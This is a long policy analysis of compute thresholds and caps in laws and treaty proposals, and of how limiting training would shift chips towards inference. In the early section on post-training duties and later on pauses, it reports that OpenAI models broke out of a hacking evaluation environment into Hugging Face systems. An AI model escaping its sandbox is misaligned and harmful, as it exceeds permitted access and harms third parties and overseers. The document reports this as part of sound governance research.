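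California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes both laws as transparency measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that similar duties recur across those rules. Developers must keep an up-to-date safety framework for severe harms, publish it (often with parts blacked out) and assess the risks of their models.

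None of these laws caps training. A developer that meets its duties may train a model with 10^27 FLOP or more.

The duties also continue after training ends, since a serious incident can happen whenever a model runs. During an internal evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The evaluation was internal inference, so a law with a training threshold can still lead to reports about inference, although OpenAI's report does not by itself prove that the Act required it.

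The United States has no federal compute threshold in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP. It also required cloud companies to report clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, or twice as many at 16-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, who have no legal duty to submit them.

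All three jurisdictions have relied on companies to report their own compute figures, and Ansari found no independent technical check in any of them. The state laws may also be temporary. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives to override state AI laws for three years.

### Caps and cluster limits in proposed treaties

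*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical limits on compute: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a global "pause button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023). No government has adopted any of them.

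| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
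| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 |

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier, since a run of that size would cost only about $2 million on the prices and utilisation assumed earlier. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the cap, developers could keep running both models but could not train new ones on that scale. The proposal separately caps post-training, the further training a base model receives after pretraining, at 10^23 FLOP. Without this second cap, developers could keep improving large existing models.

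Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose low caps on training compute because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed cap would therefore allow increasingly capable models, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms to slow this growth.

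Limits on speed support a cap on the total, because they determine how long a violation would take:

time = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

At 25 percent utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 15 months. A cluster with a tenth of that peak takes almost 13 years. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold in two weeks and their cap in four years.

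Small limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably use cooling equipment to find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container, and from outside its cooling equipment looks much like ordinary commercial air conditioning. Inspectors looking for 17 chips would have to rely on sales records, informants and tracking chips from the factory. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent to specific buildings, partly because it focuses on large sites.

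### Proposals in the United States

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of powerful models and to let the government block or delay their deployment. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out an outline based on five principles, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases, internal deployments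 and training. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build better ones, and a further law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

None of these principles is a fixed cap on training compute. The speed limit would restrict inference. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, describe a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model for its own AI research. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

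In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed regulating the split itself in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve external customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for other development. By comparison, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for development in 2025. Under an alternative proposal from the group, developers could not use a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training.

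Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders's Senate office announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. It has not become law. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that, when the bill was announced, its support was unclear and its full text had not been published.

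The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, without a compute threshold. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator could apply the first test to a model that already serves customers. Whether today's models would meet it depends mostly on how a court interprets "broad range".

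Sanders also introduced a bill on construction, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 25 March. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its central clause, which would prohibit building or upgrading "new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a broad AI law that expressly lifts the ban.

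Stanton reported at the end of November that federal legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), so even a successful bill might leave the state thresholds in place.

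### Which rules reach a site that only serves users

Suppose a data centre runs finished models for customers and does no training. The table shows how each rule would affect it.

| Rule | Status | Effect on the site |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No limit on serving, but the developer's risk and incident duties continue |
| California and New York laws | California in force, New York due in January 2027 | No limit on serving, but the developer's duties continue |
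| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Would have required a report if a cloud company's cluster was large and fast enough |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Proposal | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's speed limits | Proposals | A licence, or a ban above the higher limit |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | The government could block the release of a new model |
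| AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum | Proposal | Counts towards the required share, and auditors check it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | A ban on running any model that meets the definition |
| Data centre moratorium | In committee | No new construction or upgrades |

Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to continue, but inspectors can confirm that a site is serving users only if they can examine it. The treaty they propose would therefore put nearly every commercial AI data centre under supervision, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

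Aguirre's speed limit could have a larger effect, depending on how a regulator measured speed. He explicitly applies the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second to running a model, and approximates the speed by adding up the computing power of the whole cluster that runs it. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would reach about nine times the limit if it ran a single model. If a regulator instead measured each conversation separately, a model with 100 billion active parameters writing 100 tokens per second would use only about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, millions of times below the limit.

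The construction moratorium does not distinguish between training and inference. A company could keep serving users from its existing data centres, but it could not build another one, even for inference alone.

### What counts towards a training total

A compute threshold needs a rule for what to count, and much of the compute used to develop a model is spent running a model to produce outputs, which is technically inference. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

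Under Aguirre's own method, the total for a fine-tuned model is the compute used to train the original model, prepare the fine-tuning data and do the fine-tuning. By that logic, rollouts count too, because they produce the material the model learns from. For a distilled model, Aguirre also counts the compute used to train the larger teacher model. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 10^24 to train its student, the student's total would be 9.1 × 10^25. The compute used to train the student alone would be well below the EU threshold.

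This method stops a developer from hiding a large model's contribution inside a small one, but it requires records of where the training data came from. A developer may buy examples from another company or use text generated by someone else's model and published years earlier. According to Ansari, current regulators cannot independently detect some ways of avoiding thresholds, including distillation, fine-tuning and training spread across several providers.

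A cap usually applies to one model's total training compute as customarily reported, which excludes experiments on other models. Final runs for released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's development spending in 2024, so a cap on those runs would not directly limit most development compute.

A rule on how compute is split between training and inference has to classify work by its purpose. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share for inference, a developer could pay an outside company to run its model, generate rollouts, grade them and send back the best. The developer would report this work as customer inference, even though it was part of training. The developer could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations. The group therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or anything else saved from external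 inference. Even a minimum of 100 percent, which amounts to a pause on frontier training, would leave companies with the data they had generated before the rule began.

Models that do research are even harder to classify as training or inference. A coding agent runs the same kind of computation whether it writes a customer's website or the developer's next training program. The two cases differ in who uses the output and for what. Under Amodei's waiting period, someone would have to decide whether each internal use of a new model helped improve its successor.

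### How inspectors could classify a workload

Pretraining and serving look different from outside. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, draw steady power and exchange data after every batch. A service usually runs many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with the other groups, and the service's load rises and falls with demand. Generating tokens one at a time also strains memory more than the chips' arithmetic units.

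Cloud companies already collect much of the data needed to identify training, including chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, for billing and maintenance. A program called a classifier can learn from labelled examples which combinations of these measurements indicate training. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They used power and network measurements for the whole cluster, along with processor and memory measurements for each machine.

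That figure measures how well the classifiers separated AI training from other computer activity, not how well they would separate training from inference on the same AI chips. The customers were also cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer that disguises its work. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

Even a reliable classifier would raise many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of the forbidden jobs and 95 percent of the permitted ones. It catches 950 forbidden runs but flags 4,950 permitted jobs, so about five in six alarms are wrong. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look first, but they would need other evidence before shutting down a job.

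Reinforcement learning weakens the method further. Its rollouts look like customer inference, so a developer could generate them at a site that appears to be an ordinary service and update the model at another. Chip measurements can show that a model's parameters are being updated, but not why a model is generating text.

Scher and colleagues would supplement remote measurements with physical inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten list further options, including tamper-proof cameras, limits on bandwidth between chips, and rerunning declared workloads. In a rerun, inspectors repeat part of a job to see whether its output matches what the operator declared. Bandwidth limits make it impractical for large groups of chips to train together, while small groups can still serve users.

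A meter on each chip could count operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an operator could interfere with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, which would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. Such a meter would be much better evidence of a FLOP total than a developer's own report, but it would not show whether the chip was producing a training rollout or answering a customer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes to place auditors in the companies, give them the same access as privileged employees, and protect staff who report violations.

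### Whether the rules should cover inference

The main argument for regulating inference is that training compute no longer determines what a model can do. Hooker makes this argument against existing training thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to stay below those thresholds: using inference heavily, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that someone has already trained. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) brings these criticisms together and concludes that training thresholds are a useful first filter but also need rules for inference.

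Ansari suggests that a developer might use 10^24 FLOP of training, plus extra inference, to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. This is possible but expensive at the exchange rates Villalobos and Atkinson measured. If their general rate held over the whole range, a hundredfold cut in training would require 100 to 10,000 times as much inference for each task. A company might pay that for a few valuable problems, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, but probably not for a mass-market chatbot. The gap in the rules therefore matters more for a few dangerous uses than for ordinary services.

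Scher and colleagues accept that some models would make controls on inference necessary. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, limits on new training would come too late. They would rather stop training before anyone builds such a model, because controls on inference would be more invasive. The AI Futures Project also treats serving customers as the safer use of compute, and would require companies to devote more compute to it so that they can keep earning revenue while doing less development.

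Privacy is the most common objection to monitoring inference. A regulator can check a training run without learning anything about the public, but checking individual requests may expose what people ask their doctor's software or their employer's assistant. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues' finding that compute governance already faces serious privacy obstacles within individual countries, and argues that these are greater for inference. Inference is also harder to monitor in practice, because a large training run has one identifiable customer who books chips for weeks, while a service handles enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

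Rules for cloud companies would also not cover models that people run on their own machines. Gomes warns that restrictions on openly downloadable models move the risk elsewhere unless they come with some control on hardware. A developer could not recall such a model after people had copied it.

Ansari rates 20 possible controls on inference and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The rating concerns whether the technology exists. A second rater checked only seven of the 20 controls and gave five of them the same rating. None of the controls was adequate against a government that runs the models itself and wants to evade the rules. Many would work reasonably well with a cooperative company, so domestic law could use them sooner than a treaty between rivals could.

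Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule avoid part of the privacy problem because they restrict what developers do with their own models, not customers' requests. But auditors would have to separate research that improves models from testing, monitoring and safety work, and one experiment can serve several of these purposes. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety work, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

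## What limits on training do to the split

When a rule limits training, the developer still has its chips and must find another use for them. The number of chips freed depends on what the rule covers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.743 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of them used for development. If final training runs took a tenth of that half, as they did in 2024, four kinds of limit would have freed very different numbers of chips.

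| Limit | Use that shrinks | What takes its place | Chips released at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each run | The largest final runs | Smaller runs, experiments, reinforcement learning | Under 87,000 |
| Cap on development at 15 percent of compute | Experiments, data generation and final runs | Customer inference and safety work | About 610,000 |
| Waiting period | Research by AI agents that run the newest model | The same research with the previous model | Close to none |
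| Full pause | All development | Customer inference and safety work, with some chips idle | About 870,000 |

### A cap on each training run

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the amount at which California's legal duties begin. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Suppose the run reaches 40 percent of that, slightly more than the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. It then needs

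10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply 1.743 million chip-days every day, so it could do this much work in 1.7 days, or in 2.7 days at 25 percent utilisation. No developer would put its whole fleet on one run, but about 32,500 H100s could do the same work in three months.

The same fleet supplies about 636 million chip-days over a year, and the run uses less than half a percent of them. If OpenAI had planned a run of 10^27 FLOP and a rule limited it to 10^26, that would free 26 million chip-days, or 4 percent of the year's supply. OpenAI could use them to train several more models just under the cap, or for experiments, which a cap on single runs does not cover. Development as a whole might not shrink at all, and no chip would need to stand idle.

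The effect also depends on which operations count towards the cap. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

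The evidence in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) includes OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

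Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs to learn from, and generating them is computationally the same as inference. Such a cap could therefore raise inference's share of all operations without changing the share of chips used for development.

### Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP

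In the same essay, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. BackslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the further remark that many "used considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Outsiders had assumed much larger training runs. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's covers only most of this year's Claude models. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. Other developers may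 also use more compute than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their figures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The disclosure matters most for the thresholds in California and New York. These are set at 10^26 FLOP, which misses models that were at or near the frontier when Anthropic released them. McCandlish argues that relying on this threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies. Sacks objects that such a low threshold would impose costs on smaller developers. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses that objection by also setting minimum levels of AI revenue or research spending.

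A cap of 10^27 FLOP, the level in two of the treaty proposals, would have stopped few if any of these Claude models, and a cap of 10^26 would have allowed most of them. A government would have to set the cap well below 10^26 to change what Anthropic trains. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or four hours on OpenAI's entire fleet.

A fixed cap on training compute also limits capabilities less as training methods improve. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs may explain part of this, but McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, which a limit on FLOP does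 not restrict.

### How much of the world's compute a training limit can reach

Suppose the five leading developers use half of the world's AI compute, put half of that into development, and use a tenth of their development compute for final runs. Then

development = 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of world compute

final runs = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5 percent of world compute

The first assumption is an upper limit, since Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at under half. The earlier estimate used 38 percent and came to only 19 percent for development and 2 percent for final runs. The even split is based on OpenAI's spending in 2025. Using Anthropic's 60 percent for development, which Epoch AI reports for the same year, would raise the result to 30 percent. The figure of one-tenth for final runs comes from OpenAI in 2024, and using MiniMax's 23 percent instead would more than double the result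 for final runs. As before, the calculation treats shares of spending as shares of chips and ignores training by everyone outside the five companies.

These percentages are small beside the industry's growth. If the five developers stopped every final training run and left the chips idle, the loss would equal 2.5 percent of the world's stock of AI chips, an amount the industry adds in about eight days at the pace of 2025. If they stopped all development and left the chips idle, the loss would equal 25 percent of the stock, which takes ten or eleven weeks to add.

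### Replacing capped training with inference

A developer whose training is capped can try to make up the difference with longer computation on each task. The power law from the discussion of how developers choose their mix gives a rough price for this. Let training and inference matter equally, so that

quality = √(training × inference)

A developer with 100 units of compute gets the highest quality, 50, by using 50 units each for training and inference. If a rule caps training at 25 units, the developer needs 100 units of inference to keep quality at 50, because training times inference must still equal 2,500. Total compute rises from 100 to 125 units, and inference's share rises from 50 to 80 percent.

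If the developer can't get more compute, it moves the 25 released units to inference. Quality is then √(25 × 75), or about 43.3, a loss of 13 percent. Losing 13 percent of its compute, with freedom to divide the rest, would hurt the developer equally, because quality in this formula doubles when both inputs double. The 13 percent is not a forecast of how far a benchmark score would fall.

The developer uses all its chips in either case, but an additional chip is worth less because the developer can use it only for inference. In the table, training stays capped at 25 units while the developer's total compute grows.

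| Total compute | Inference under the cap | Training share | Quality relative to no cap | Value of one more unit relative to no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 25 percent | 87 percent | 58 percent |
| 200 | 175 | 13 percent | 66 percent | 38 percent |
| 400 | 375 | 6 percent | 48 percent | 26 percent |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A developer growing that fast would move from the top row to the bottom row in a year, so a fixed cap that has little effect at first can soon weaken the developer's reason to buy more chips, even while all its existing chips are in use.

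The formula probably understates the loss under a tight cap, because training and inference are partly complements. But it could also overstate the loss, because it assumes that a model's quality depends only on the number of operations used to train it. A developer could use the compute freed by the cap to run experiments and find better training methods, unless the rule limits experiments too.

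### A cap on all development compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project call for a rule that does limit experiments. Companies would record and classify every job on their chips, then publish the totals after an independent audit. The rule would cap "capabilities R&D", which covers experiments, data generation, training, and the internal inference that supports them. Their illustration shows a developer before and after it moves compute away from this work.

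| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Checking for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Capabilities R&D | 64 percent | 19 percent |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

The small remainder in each column is customer inference that counts towards the cap because the developer later trains on the results. The numbers are invented, and they start with much less customer inference than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2025. The released chips are all put to work, with idle capacity staying at 7 percent while every permitted use grows about 2.7-fold. This assumes that customers would use 2.7 times as much compute.

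The change would be smaller at OpenAI. Cutting development from half to 15 percent of its end-2025 fleet would free about 610,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them served customers, customer inference would grow by 70 percent.

Since the cap is a percentage, a developer can use more chips for development if it also adds chips to serve customers. At 15 percent, it needs almost seven more chips in total for each one it adds to development. OpenAI would need a fleet of 5.8 million chips to get back to the 870,000 it used for development at the end of 2025. It would reach that size in about ten months if its fleet kept quadrupling each year. A percentage cap therefore gives developers a reason to build inference capacity, unlike a cap set as a fixed number of chips.

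Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to see why such a cap could slow research. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × development compute^0.45

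If compute falls from 50 to 15 percent of the same fleet and research labour stays constant, progress slows by about 42 percent. To make up for it, the developer would need 2.7 times as much research labour, which includes work by AI agents. Hiring that many people would be hard, and running more agents uses the compute that the rule caps.

The research organisation METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half once growth in development compute is counted as a separate cause, and that this favours rules on development compute. The 42 percent figure is an illustration, because the exponents behind it are assumptions about how research works.

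Enforcement is the weak point. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to evade it. They think further audit measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a developer that reports using 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would impose a percentage cap on frontier research and a waiting period from April 2027. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead et al., *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The cap would cover training, experiments and the running of AI agents.

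### A waiting period between models

A waiting period restricts internal inference, because researchers cannot immediately use a new model to build the next one. Under SB 27, the developer could still train the new model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security.

Hardly any chips go idle, because researchers keep using agents that run the previous model and training on the next model can continue. Internal inference might rise, since an older model often needs more attempts or longer reasoning to do the same job. If the company is allowed to sell the new model immediately, some capacity could move to serving customers. The main loss is that researchers get worse help from their agents, which would not show up in a count of chips by purpose.

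How much this slows development depends on how long the wait is and how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes a model every 90 days and waits 14 days each time, its researchers can use the newest model for 76 of every 90 days. If it waits 90 days, they are always one model behind.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are highly uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small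 improvement to a model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the experiment hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His complaint is about safety, but a wait this short would also barely change how a developer divides its chips between training and inference.

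### Anthropic's delay and a full pause

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the delay was to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He added that no incident had prompted it.

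The delay probably left few chips idle. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply about 50 million chip-days in six weeks. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 6 percent of that capacity, and a run three times as large would use about 18 percent. The fleet has grown since then, which lowers both figures. Smaller-scale research continued and could use the chips, and the run was only postponed.

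Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true setback is slightly longer. Such a small setback is plausible because research continued during the six weeks. What Anthropic learns in that time can improve the postponed run, which can also use any chips that arrive in the meantime.

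Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is considering how it would affect Anthropic's position in the race, while the AI Futures Project is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive. A delay can set Anthropic back significantly against its competitors while barely changing that date.

Accidents can also force labs to pause model training. In July 2026 Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had made OpenAI do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

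A full pause would stop experiments as well as large training runs. It would free half of OpenAI's chips and, across the five leading developers, up to 25 percent of the world's compute. Existing models would stay in service, and some of the freed chips could run safety tests or let those models compute for longer on each task. If the rule allowed it, developers would also generate training data to use after the pause.

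How a developer uses its training clusters during a pause would depend heavily on how long the pause lasts. The developer has good reason to keep them ready for a few weeks, even if some sit idle, but during a year-long pause it would try hard to find customers to use them.

A long pause would also remove one source of savings in inference. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said a new generation of models is normally three times cheaper to serve, according to a summary of an interview in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Without the next generation, the same work would need about three times as much compute as it would with it, apart from any savings from better chips and serving software. That would help keep chips released from training in use, but at a higher cost per answer.

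### Whether customers would use the released chips

Supporters of reallocation expect customers to use the compute that training gives up, and there is evidence for this. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Anthropic could have used extra chips to serve them immediately. OpenAI's history also supports this expectation, as inference grew from roughly a quarter of its compute to half between 2024 and 2025 without any rule forcing the change.

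The opposing argument is that developers build so much capacity because they are racing to train better models, and that revenue depends on winning that race. Rao said in the same interview that Anthropic keeps a minimum level of compute for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. He also said that customers switch to a new Claude Opus model as soon as it appears. A company that protects development this way considers it a better use of a chip than customer inference. If a rule removed that use, the company would have less reason to pay for the chip.

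The effect depends on whether the limit binds one company or all of them. Rao's minimum makes sense for a company that would fall behind its rivals without it. If every developer stops training, no customer can leave for a better model, so each existing model earns money for longer and training's share shrinks under the lifetime formula. For example, if a pause extended a model's service from six months to eighteen at a steady rate of use, the model would serve three times as many tokens. An even split between training and inference over the model's life would become 25 percent training and 75 percent inference.

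Customers would have to absorb a lot of compute in the meantime. At OpenAI's split, customer inference would have to grow by up to 70 percent under a 15 percent cap on development, and double under a full pause. If customer use grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, it would fill the gap in four to six months. But part of the recent growth came from new models that could do jobs the old ones could not, and nobody has observed how demand changes when models stop improving.

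Caps on single runs and waiting periods would leave few chips for customers, because development itself would use almost all of those released. If development were capped, the usage limits of 2026 suggest that customers would quickly take many of the released chips, though perhaps at lower prices. The case for continued demand is weakest under a long pause. Chips already installed would probably be put to use after some months, since running them costs much less than buying them did. But developers would probably have less reason to keep adding capacity at the old rate when new models no longer brought in new kinds of work.

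### Training that moves to another country

A national limit may also shift training abroad. Chips that serve customers work best near them, but a training run can take place wherever there is enough power and hardware. A cap on single runs is the easiest limit to avoid by relocating, unless the law covers everything a developer does worldwide. OpenAI's final runs would need about 87,000 H100-equivalents on average, less than a fifth of what Amazon's Indiana campus held at the end of 2025, while moving all of OpenAI's development would take almost two such campuses.

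If a developer did move its training abroad, it could use the chips it left behind to serve customers. Compute in the country with the rule would then shift sharply towards inference, while the worldwide split would stay about the same. The foreign site would need its own chips, so total demand for chips could rise.

A treaty would have to close this route, but of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict access to cloud computing from countries that have not joined. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that new chips could be tracked, because a handful of firms control the essential steps of production and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. They are much less confident about chips already sold. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of these to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of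 them to China, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

Kaplan's disclosure makes this problem worse. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need almost ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, but only one month for 10^25 FLOP. If frontier models need considerably less than 10^26, a site small enough to escape notice could train a model close to the frontier, provided its operators knew the methods. BackslashN calls the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such plan assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms if inspectors watched every cluster large enough to use them.

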